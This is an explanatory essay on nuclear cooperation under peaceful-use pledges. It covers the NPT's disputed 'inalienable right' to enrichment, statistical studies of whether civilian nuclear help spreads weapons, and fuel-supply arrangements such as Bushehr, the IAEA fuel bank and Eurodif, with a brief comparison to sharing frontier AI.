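# Sharing Sensitive Nuclear Technology on Peaceful-Use Pledges, and Whether Access to Frontier AI Could Work the Same Way

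## The bargain: technology in return for a promise of peaceful use

Civil nuclear cooperation is the trade in reactors, fuel, equipment and know-how between states that have nuclear technology and states that want it. Since the 1950s, most of this trade has had two conditions. The recipient gives the supplier (a state, or a company under its law) a peaceful-use pledge, a binding promise not to use what it receives for weapons or other stated military purposes. The recipient also agrees to let outsiders check that it keeps the promise. These checks are done mainly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, whose accounting, monitoring and inspection are called safeguards.

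Reactors and their fuel make up most of the trade. The hardest arguments are about enrichment and reprocessing, because either kind of plant can produce material for a power station or a bomb.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two forms behave alike chemically, so plants separate them by their slight difference in weight. Operators usually turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands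 of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. To enrich uranium further, an operator runs the gas through again or rearranges the pipes. Fuel is also closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 has already been removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 24 at 4% enrichment, which is enough for reactor fuel, and to four at 20%. At 90%, there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. By the industry's standard measure of effort, a plant that has reached 4% has done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and one that has reached 20% has done about nine-tenths. These figures assume that the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.

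Reprocessing starts with used fuel. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. While the plutonium stays in the used fuel, the intense radiation makes it very hard to steal or handle. In a reprocessing plant, operators working behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel rods, dissolve them in acid and chemically separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel. Japan, which has few energy resources of its own, gives this reuse as its reason for reprocessing.

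Most specialists regard getting the material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report for US legislators. A state with either kind of plant has completed most of that step, whatever its reasons for building the plant. Many owners have had no weapons programme. The same report lists Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries with commercial enrichment plants, and none of them has nuclear weapons. An outsider can see what a plant is able to do but must judge its owner's future intentions.

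### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The United States began by sharing almost nothing. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress barred exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The bar applied even to Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. That same year, a group of American experts produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on international control. According to *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (Sokolski and Squassoni, 2025), the group concluded that enrichment and plutonium separation were too close to bomb-making for inspection ever to be reliable protection, and that no nation should do either on its own. The experts wanted an international authority to run such plants, but the great powers could not agree on one.

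Secrecy also failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the knowledge several nations now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed that the governments principally involved hand over part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allot it for use in agriculture, medicine and above all electricity. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without the mutual suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse.

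Congress replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 123 let the United States supply reactors and fuel to a country that had signed a formal cooperation agreement, now known as a 123 agreement. Canada and Taiwan had agreements by 1955, and Australia and South Korea by 1956. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and grew into an inspectorate, which Eisenhower had hoped to do without at the start. It never became the large fuel bank he had proposed in his speech, though its board approved a modest one in 2010.

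Atoms for Peace was only partly motivated by generosity. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich describes it as also an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, to draw public attention away from the atom's military uses and to shape the new world order. The United States could insist on its terms because its government agencies were the only sellers of enriched uranium outside the communist world until European plants opened in the late 1970s.

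### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned a practice between pairs of states into a general exchange. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, and most of the obligations fall on them.

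- **Article II:** they undertake not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices.
- **Article III:** they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, which they do by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Suppliers have a duty here too. No member may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.
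- **Article IV:** all members keep an "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

The five weapon states promise in Article I not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The pledge in Article II covers only nuclear explosives, so it doesn't rule out a reactor for a submarine.

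### Does Article IV cover enrichment?

The words "enrichment" and "reprocessing" do not appear in the treaty. The drafters knew about both and deliberately left them out of Article IV, according to *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the phrase "peaceful purposes". The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a Washington think tank, found neither an explicit right to enrichment and reprocessing plants nor a specific prohibition on them. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, read Article IV the same way.

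Many governments nevertheless read the treaty as granting a right to develop the fuel cycle. In May 2026 Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, said every state has a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle" (*Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). Russia's delegate told the same conference that the treaty sets no limit on the fuel cycle or on the level of enrichment (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Iran has continued to press the point, and in December its mission in Vienna denied that any binding instrument caps enrichment at 3%, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026).

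This side has a decent textual argument. Article IV begins by ruling out any reading of the treaty that would affect the right, which suggests that states already had the right and gave up only what Articles I and II prohibit. "Production" of nuclear energy can plausibly include making fuel. The right also applies "without discrimination", so it is awkward to tell a member in good standing that it may not have what Japan and Germany have.

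Sokolski and Squassoni argue the opposite, partly from the negotiating record. Some delegations tried and failed to have the treaty include a right to the entire fuel cycle. British and Swedish diplomats, among others, objected that making fuel was the activity the treaty was meant to prevent. They were assured that the subject would come up later, but it never did. Sokolski and Squassoni also argue that a country that makes its own fuel could produce bombs within weeks or months, too fast for inspectors' warnings to be of use, so fuel-making cannot count as safely peaceful. The negotiating record supports the absence of a right better than it supports a ban, because the delegates who wanted fuel-making excluded also failed.

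American officials have disagreed about whether the NPT gives countries a right to enrich uranium. Members of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations publicly accepted that Iran had this right, which Sokolski and Squassoni call a mistake. In 2014, the Congressional Research Service wrote of a right "under the NPT" to develop fuel production. But in May 2026, the US representative Christopher Yeaw told the treaty's review conference that there was no "inalienable right" to enrich, according to Sokolski's *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?*.

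A narrower reading relies on the closing words of Article IV's first paragraph, which tie the right to "conformity with Articles I and II". *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, treats enrichment as part of the right but holds that a state loses that right by working on weapons. The dispute then shifts from what the text means to how one state has behaved, which is no easier to settle. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) pointed to two IAEA findings, over twenty years, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Gokmen (2026), in *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports Iran's answer that no legal limit on enrichment applies while the IAEA supervises the work, as it had in Iran.

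The members are unlikely to clear this up soon. The 2026 review conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language about Iran, and Iran objected both to that language and to the removal of a passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. The treaty has 191 members, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), and amending it would take a majority of them, including all five weapon states.

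On the text alone, a non-nuclear-weapon state that keeps its other obligations probably does not violate the treaty by enriching uranium, but that does not mean anyone has to sell it an enrichment plant. The phrase "fullest possible" gives suppliers considerable discretion over what is possible, though the Non-Aligned Movement rejects any restriction on technology that peaceful uses require. Suppliers can use that discretion to offer conditional agreements, which secure by contract promises they could not demand under the treaty.

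### The four parts of a conditional transfer

Every transfer of this kind has four parts: what is handed over, the pledge of peaceful use, the check that the pledge is kept, and the remedy if it is broken. The treaty sets a minimum for some of these, and bilateral agreements add to it. The US requirements in the table come from *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026).

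| Part | In the NPT | In a standard US 123 agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|
| The thing handed over | The "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information | Chiefly reactors, their critical parts and fuel; each export also needs a licence or other authorisation |
| The pledge | No nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | No explosives and no other military use; no retransfer, enrichment or reprocessing of supplied material without US consent |
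| The check | IAEA safeguards on all the recipient's nuclear material | The same, plus safeguards in perpetuity on what the United States supplied |
| The remedy | None in the text | A US right to demand the return of supplied items, and of bomb-usable material made with them, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement |

Congress added many of the US conditions in 1978, four years after India's first nuclear test. The perpetual safeguards fill a gap in the treaty, since Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice.

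A deal can be strong in one of these parts and weak in another. A check is of little use if it detects a violation too late for anyone to act. When a recipient asks to reprocess spent fuel in a newer plant, US law therefore requires officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether they would learn of a diversion well before the recipient could turn the material into an explosive. The remedy depends on what the supplier provided. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and a supplier can stop sending it. The supplier will find it harder to recover equipment from a government that refuses to return it, and it cannot take back an engineer's knowledge of how to build centrifuges. The remedy also depends on the supplier's willingness to act. US law requires an end to nuclear exports after certain violations, but Kerr and Nikitin note that the President can waive the cut-off on national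 security grounds, subject to review by Congress.

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because a small number of suppliers control systems that many countries want for civilian purposes but that someone could also use to cause serious harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. With hosted access, a customer uses the model over a network while the weights stay with the provider. AI chips are specialised processors for training and running these models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, and several proposals since then have borrowed directly from Atoms for Peace. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author see two obstacles to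 a similar bargain: AI has no obvious counterpart to weapons-grade uranium, and there are not yet reliable ways to verify that an advanced model is safe.

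## Deciding whether to share: does peaceful assistance spread weapons?

Governments and analysts have given three answers to whether a supplier should share sensitive nuclear technologies: refuse, share them on conditions, or treat access to them as the recipient's right. The choice depends partly on whether peaceful help makes a recipient more likely to build a bomb, which political scientists have tried to settle with statistics.

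### Refuse, bargain or deliver

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the best-known case for refusing to share. In a 1976 article, *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, he argued that a state could come within a short step of a weapon while keeping every promise. A pledge then offers little protection, because inspectors have no violation to report until the state takes the last step.

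Henry Sokolski, director of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US think tank, takes the same view of enrichment and reprocessing today. The centre has promoted Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* and favours the "gold standard", a 123 agreement in which the recipient gives up both technologies. The United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in 2009, and Taiwan did later.

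Some on this side are also wary of reactors. Sokolski has called light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, "nuclear bomb starter kits" because their used fuel contains plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link* cites the pro-nuclear campaigner Michael Shellenberger as support. He accepts that power plants bring a country closer to a weapon but sees this as an advantage, because the possibility that it could build one may deter enemies.

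Supporters of conditional sharing argue that a country buying reactors depends on its supplier for fuel, parts and services for decades, and that the supplier can attach terms to all of them. A US National Security Council report made this argument as early as 1957 (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). In the debate over Saudi Arabia, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Letter Congress Nonproliferation Experts Supports Nuclear Energy Cooperation Saudi Arabia* favoured binding the kingdom's programme in a "web" of US conditions and controls that would hinder any later weapons effort. Supporters also argue that refusal achieves little when a less demanding seller is available.

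The Non-Aligned Movement gives the third answer when it claims a right to the full fuel cycle. On this view, the recipient has already earned the technology by giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspection, so a supplier that sets further conditions is demanding more than the recipient agreed to, and one that refuses to share is breaking its own obligations under the treaty.

### Will a rival sell it anyway?

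The claim about rival suppliers is fairly strong for reactors. Firms from five countries (the United States, China, France, Russia and South Korea) build most of the world's power reactors. American vendors had sold only four of the 60 reactors under construction in 2017. Miller advises Washington not to demand the gold standard, because a customer can turn to Russia, which requires no such promise.

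Safeguards may still apply when a supplier loses a sale to a competitor. All five countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 exporting states that agree on non-binding guidelines for nuclear exports. Since 1992, those guidelines have called for safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear facilities. A contributor to *The US Role in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, doubted that a revived American industry would raise standards around the world. The contributor argued that Russia and China have their own reasons to avoid accidents and new nuclear powers, and have joined most of the same agreements.

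For enrichment and reprocessing, the claim is much weaker. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) lists every transfer he could confirm between 1945 and 2000, including bomb designs, bomb material and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Only six governments are listed as suppliers: the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, West Germany and Pakistan. From the 1960s onwards, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for such help, and both refused. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked several sales, or had safeguards added to them. According to Miller, Russia has no recent history of exporting either technology, and China's sensitive exports became fewer and narrower after it joined the Suppliers Group in 2004.

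A supplier should therefore ask which rival would sell the particular item, and on what terms. If every seller assumes that another will make the sale, they may all loosen their conditions. Several studies have warned of such a race to the bottom in nuclear exports.

### Counting agreements

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the broadest statistical case against sharing. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and compared countries' agreements with their later weapons activity. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The paper also includes case studies of India and Pakistan.

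Fuhrmann extends the finding to help that most people regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that assistance leaves behind trained people, who make a bomb easier to build, and a nuclear bureaucracy, which may come to lobby for one. He had set out this explanation a year earlier in his doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. Its statistical analysis used Cox regression to estimate how a factor changes the yearly chance that a country without a weapons programme starts one, or that a country without a weapon acquires one.

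Fuhrmann's measure is weak because he counts agreements, and an agreement may lead to a reactor, a few exchange visits or nothing. Miller found more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor in the period. Miller also considers the broad question close to circular, because nobody can build a bomb without some nuclear knowledge, so countries with bombs will nearly always have acquired such knowledge.

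Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the agency, which provides the aid in return for pledges of peaceful use. But the aid may not be the cause, because governments request these projects, and a government already interested in a bomb has more reason to ask for help with fuel than with cancer treatment.

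### Who asks for help, and who gets it

Every study of this kind faces a selection problem, because countries do not receive assistance at random. A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help to learn things that would help it build one. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon. If Sweden had gone on to build one, a simple comparison would have made the energy programme look like the cause, even though the interest in a weapon came first.

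Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same agreements to study why states offer civilian help, and found that strategic motives explained far more than concern about the spread of weapons. Suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour has more reason than most to want a bomb, and a supplier with the same enemy is also more likely to help it. In his thesis, Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, and that states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to.

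These patterns would make assistance look more dangerous than it is, but selection can also make it look safer. If suppliers turn away the countries they most suspect, the recipients will be an unusually safe group, and their good record will be weak evidence of what would happen if everyone got help.

Fuhrmann analyses when weapons programmes began, which partly guards against mistaking an effect for a cause, because an agreement cannot have caused a programme that was already under way. This doesn't help with governments that signed agreements in the hope of having a bomb later, because an outside researcher can see what a government signed and built but not how badly it wanted a weapon.

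The later studies compare like with like as far as they can, by taking account of wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances.

### Help with the sensitive parts

Kroenig's study tests only sensitive assistance, not ordinary civilian cooperation. Twelve countries in his data had received sensitive assistance by 2000. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received it.

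Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raised a country's yearly risk of acquiring a bomb by 711%, to about eight times the risk for a similar country without help, after controlling for wealth, industry, security threats, alliances, type of government and trade. The estimate is very imprecise, since the standard error he reports implies a 95% range from roughly twice the risk to 28 times. Industrial capacity had an even larger effect, multiplying the risk by about thirty.

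He dealt with selection in two ways. First, he repeated the analysis on only the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, so every government compared wanted a bomb. Assistance still raised the risk by 338%. Second, he matched each recipient in each year with the most similar non-recipient, and the estimated increase rose above 1,200%. The first test is more persuasive, because matching can only remove measured differences.

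The small number of cases is a more serious problem. The result holds without any one of China, Israel or Pakistan, but not without any two of them. Kroenig acknowledges this and points out that dropping two would leave only one successful recipient.

Those three cases are also poor examples of peaceful sharing. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant, and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. The Soviet Union helped China partly so that China could better deter an American attack. China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium. Kroenig counts this kind of help together with plants sold for civilian use, like the French reprocessing technology sold to Japan. His figures are good evidence that outside help speeds up a state that is trying to build a bomb, but much weaker evidence about the effect of selling a plant to a state with no weapons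 programme, under a pledge and with inspectors present.

Kroenig also tested the effect of reactor assistance, and the result contradicts Fuhrmann. Countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, although the link was statistically significant only in some versions of the model. Kroenig suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working, which would lend some support to the view that supply is a duty, at least for reactors. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated Fuhrmann directly in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*.

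### The record of power reactors

Miller asks whether countries that actually build power reactors go on to seek weapons more often than others, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. His data start in 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid, and each observation is one country in one year.

| Miller's comparison | No power reactor | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (reactor running) | 0.25% | 0.17% |
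| The same (reactor running or under construction) | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Countries seeking weapons that acquired them | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The last three rows also count reactors under construction. The first two rows show differences in opposite directions, and both depend on very few events. The 0.17% is based on a single new weapons programme, and the 0.51% on only a handful. If reactors made no difference, a gap as large as the second row's would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

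Miller then ran nine regression models, using three definitions of an energy programme and progressively more controls for wealth, industry and politics. To reduce the risk of mistaking cause for effect, he compared each year's reactors with weapons activity in the following year. None of the models showed a statistically significant effect, and in seven the estimate was negative. With the broadest definition and controls for economic and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, though this difference was not statistically significant. Countries with a large industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one.

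Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, since both reactors and weapons programmes are rare. They can rule out a very strong link more convincingly than a modest one. The results also depend on how researchers classify individual countries. Miller counts North Korea as having had no energy programme, because it hid its reactors for years and never connected them to power lines. If North Korea is counted as having had one, half of the weapons-seekers with energy programmes succeeded, compared with two of the seven without.

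He also considers selection effects. Suppliers might have kept reactors from the most dangerous countries, but he finds that they managed this only with Libya, which had already begun seeking weapons. Countries with energy programmes might also have been easier to pressure for other reasons. They were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, but they traded less and were less likely to receive American aid. He acknowledges that he can't rule out a hidden difference in motive.

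He argues that the link is weak because reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign contracts and large buildings attract spies and inspectors. American intelligence was far less likely to underestimate weapons programmes in countries with power reactors, but it was no more accurate, because it overestimated them much more often. Countries with reactors also have something to lose, since most reactors need imported fuel, and in 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors.

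Sweden is the clearest example. By 1963 its officials had found that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper than the design that suited a weapons programme. The fuel would have to come from the United States, which required inspections and kept the price low to encourage Sweden to choose these reactors. Sweden had begun its nuclear programme with a bomb in mind, but came to depend on a supplier that opposed a Swedish bomb. This dependence was one of several reasons Sweden gave up the idea.

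The same mechanism may explain why Fuhrmann's findings differ from Miller's. A training scheme or a small research reactor passes on knowledge, but it attracts less attention than a power station, and losing it would hurt the recipient far less. Miller left research reactors out of his study, which is a real gap because India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in one that Canada had supplied.

### Could a determined state manage alone?

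All these studies measure what help adds, which depends on what a state could do without it. R. Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), argues that a country with fairly modest technical skills can build and run gas centrifuges by itself. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost no detectable signs. According to Miller's summary of the history, most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so without being caught. If Kemp is right, refusing to sell an enrichment plant does less to prevent the spread of weapons than it appears to, and a government that wants a bomb may prefer a secret plant to an inspected one.

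Iraq's experience partly supports this, because lack of help slowed its weapons program but did not stop it. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq tried centrifuges and several other enrichment methods before settling on electromagnetic separation. Kroenig cites the many billions of dollars it spent without getting a bomb as proof of how hard the work is without help. Yet Iraq acquired much of its enrichment technology without the outside world noticing, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War, which it had started for other reasons, ended the program.

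Alexander Montgomery questions how much nuclear assistance helps the states that receive it. Designs and parts are of limited use without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain only by doing the work. In 2005 he argued that states buying from suppliers such as Pakistan would still struggle without it. He later went further in a chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, on cases in which assistance impedes a nuclear programme. Libya fits his argument because it never built a bomb, even though Pakistan gave it enrichment technology and a weapon design.

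Kroenig agrees that tacit knowledge matters but thinks a supplier can provide it. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. The two positions are compatible, because whether equipment is soon running or sits in crates may depend on whether experienced people come with it.

### What a supplier can infer

For power reactors, the evidence favours sharing on conditions. Even if Miller's 40% is a real effect, it raises a small risk. A yearly chance of 0.2% would become about 0.28%, or a rise from roughly 8% to 11% over forty years. But the low risk depends on the conditions. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired weapons while they had energy programmes, and in each case the threat of penalties was absent, weak or soon waived. A supplier that sells reactors without inspections, or that would never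 interrupt the fuel, can't count on the risk staying this low. It also shouldn't assume that training and research reactors are safer to supply because they are smaller.

The statistics can't settle the question for enrichment and reprocessing. Most countries with such plants have not built bombs. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed fuel-cycle facilities without acquiring weapons. But the restraints that make reactors tolerable work less well for these plants. A country that enriches its own uranium no longer depends on foreign fuel, so its suppliers lose much of their leverage over it. Its engineers also learn skills they could use in a second, secret plant. And a supplier that has misjudged the recipient has less time to react.

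The request itself is informative, because neither kind of plant makes much economic sense for a country with only a few reactors. A supplier can fairly ask why such a country wants one. The reason may be honest, such as fear of a fuel cut-off, which the supplier could address by guaranteeing deliveries.

All this makes a good case for withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology by default, as long as the supplier understands that refusal mainly delays the recipient. It makes a weaker case for the gold standard, because a government can refuse to supply an enrichment plant without making the recipient promise never to build one. Miller's warning about losing customers to Russia also applies much more to demanding that promise than to refusing to supply the plant.

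## Choosing what to hand over: fuel, a sealed plant, a shared plant or the know-how

A supplier that decides to help another country with nuclear power must also choose how much to hand over. It can sell fuel and take it back after use, sell a share in a plant on its own soil, build a sealed plant in the recipient's country, develop the technology jointly with partners, or teach the recipient to build plants for itself. The further down this list the supplier goes, the less it can take back if the recipient breaks its pledge or a hostile government comes to power.

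### Fuel, with the used fuel sent back

Under a fuel-supply deal, the supplier enriches the uranium at home and makes the fuel rods, and the recipient loads them into its reactor. A take-back clause requires the recipient to return the used fuel once it has cooled, so plutonium doesn't build up in the country. The recipient gets electricity and its engineers learn to run a reactor, but they don't learn to make fuel or reprocess it.

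Russia made such a deal with Iran for the reactor at Bushehr. A West German company had started building it in 1975 and left after the 1979 revolution, and Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. The United States wanted Russia to drop the project, but according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*, American officials said in 2002 that they would stop objecting in public if Russia reduced the risk, for example by requiring Iran to return the used fuel. A year later John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told Congress that Iran could build more than 80 weapons if it ran the reactor for five or six years and then left the NPT. His figure assumed that Iran also had a reprocessing plant, which it was not known to have. In the agreement they signed in February 2005, Russia promised to supply fuel for ten years and Iran promised to return it after use.

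The return clause had held up the deal, partly because Iran argued that it owned the fuel it had bought and that Russia should pay to get it back. Kudrik (2003) quotes the Russian minister for nuclear energy agreeing. Another difficulty was that the used fuel had to cool in Iranian ponds before its return. One Russian official expected this to take two years, while others told the Americans three to five. Even a take-back clause that works perfectly therefore leaves several years' worth of used fuel in the recipient's hands.

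Far more than that seems to have stayed at Bushehr. The head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, put the stock at 210 tonnes of used fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). In The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026), Dmitry Gorchakov of the environmental group Bellona estimates that such a reactor would have produced roughly this much since it joined the grid in 2011, and infers that the fuel has been accumulating in Iran despite the agreement. He bases this on the total, not on shipping records, but the oldest of that fuel has now cooled for much longer than five years. He still thinks military use is very unlikely, because the IAEA accounts for the fuel and Iran would need a complex plant to extract the plutonium.

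A supplier has more control over fuel it has yet to deliver than over fuel it has already handed over. Russia delivered the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor in the winter of 2007–08, under IAEA seals. World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor* reports that the delivery followed months of delay, which Russia blamed on unpaid bills and Iran on Western pressure. The reactor kept running when Rosatom evacuated most of its staff because of the war that began in February 2026, but Iran still needs fuel deliveries. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid* describes a scheduled shutdown during which the plant took on new fuel and Rosatom specialists helped with repairs.

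Russia's control over Bushehr's fuel has not given it much influence over the rest of Iran's programme. Iran said in 2005 that it would keep developing its own fuel cycle, and it did so at other plants. Bushehr is not among the country's five largest power stations, so losing its output would be more a nuisance than a disaster. A fuel cut-off is a stronger threat against a country that gets much of its electricity from imported fuel.

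### Insurance against a cut-off

The IAEA set up its fuel bank for customers who fear that a supplier will stop deliveries over an unrelated dispute. The bank keeps 90 tonnes of IAEA-owned low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. Governments and a private American organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave $150 million, enough to run the bank for about twenty years. Russia has kept a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia since 2010, but it owns that uranium itself.

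The IAEA will sell from the bank only as a last resort, and only if the buyer meets these criteria:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant;
- the buyer cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of the buyer's declared material;
- the IAEA's board has no safeguards issue concerning the buyer under consideration;
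- the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

The buyer pays the full cost of restocking. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and it needs the IAEA's agreement before enriching it further, reprocessing it or passing it on.

These rules stop a government that cheats and loses its supplier from turning to the bank. They also shut out some of the governments most worried about a cut-off. Iran, with its long record of safeguards disputes, would have struggled to qualify for much of the past twenty years. The bank also doesn't supply finished fuel rods, so a customer cut off by its only rod-maker would still have to find another.

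According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the Kazakh plant has had no requests since the bank opened in 2019. The bank is a form of insurance, so a lack of requests doesn't show that it has failed. But *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology*, a 2006 Princeton University workshop report by Habib, Jain and colleagues, had already warned that guarantees of this kind would have limited appeal. The ordinary fuel market works well, a promise from abroad can never be as secure as a plant at home, and some governments want enrichment for prestige or to keep the option of building a weapon.

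### A share in a plant abroad

If a promise of fuel is too weak, a supplier can offer part-ownership of the plant that makes it. France did this with Eurodif, an enrichment company founded in 1973. The plant stood in France, the partners helped to pay for it, and each could buy a share of the output. France did not share the enrichment technology with its partners, who included Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. (Iran bought its 10% from Sweden in 1974, according to the Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, though other accounts list it as a founder.)

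Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes what went wrong. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's enriched uranium. In 1977 he paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The revolution came in 1979, the year the plant opened. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, so the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled only at the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion.

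By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver, although Iran still held an indirect stake in Eurodif. Eurodif never sent Iran any fuel. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, and they say France acted under American pressure. They tend to leave out that Iran cancelled first, but the episode supports part of their complaint, because Iran could get money from its shares but not uranium.

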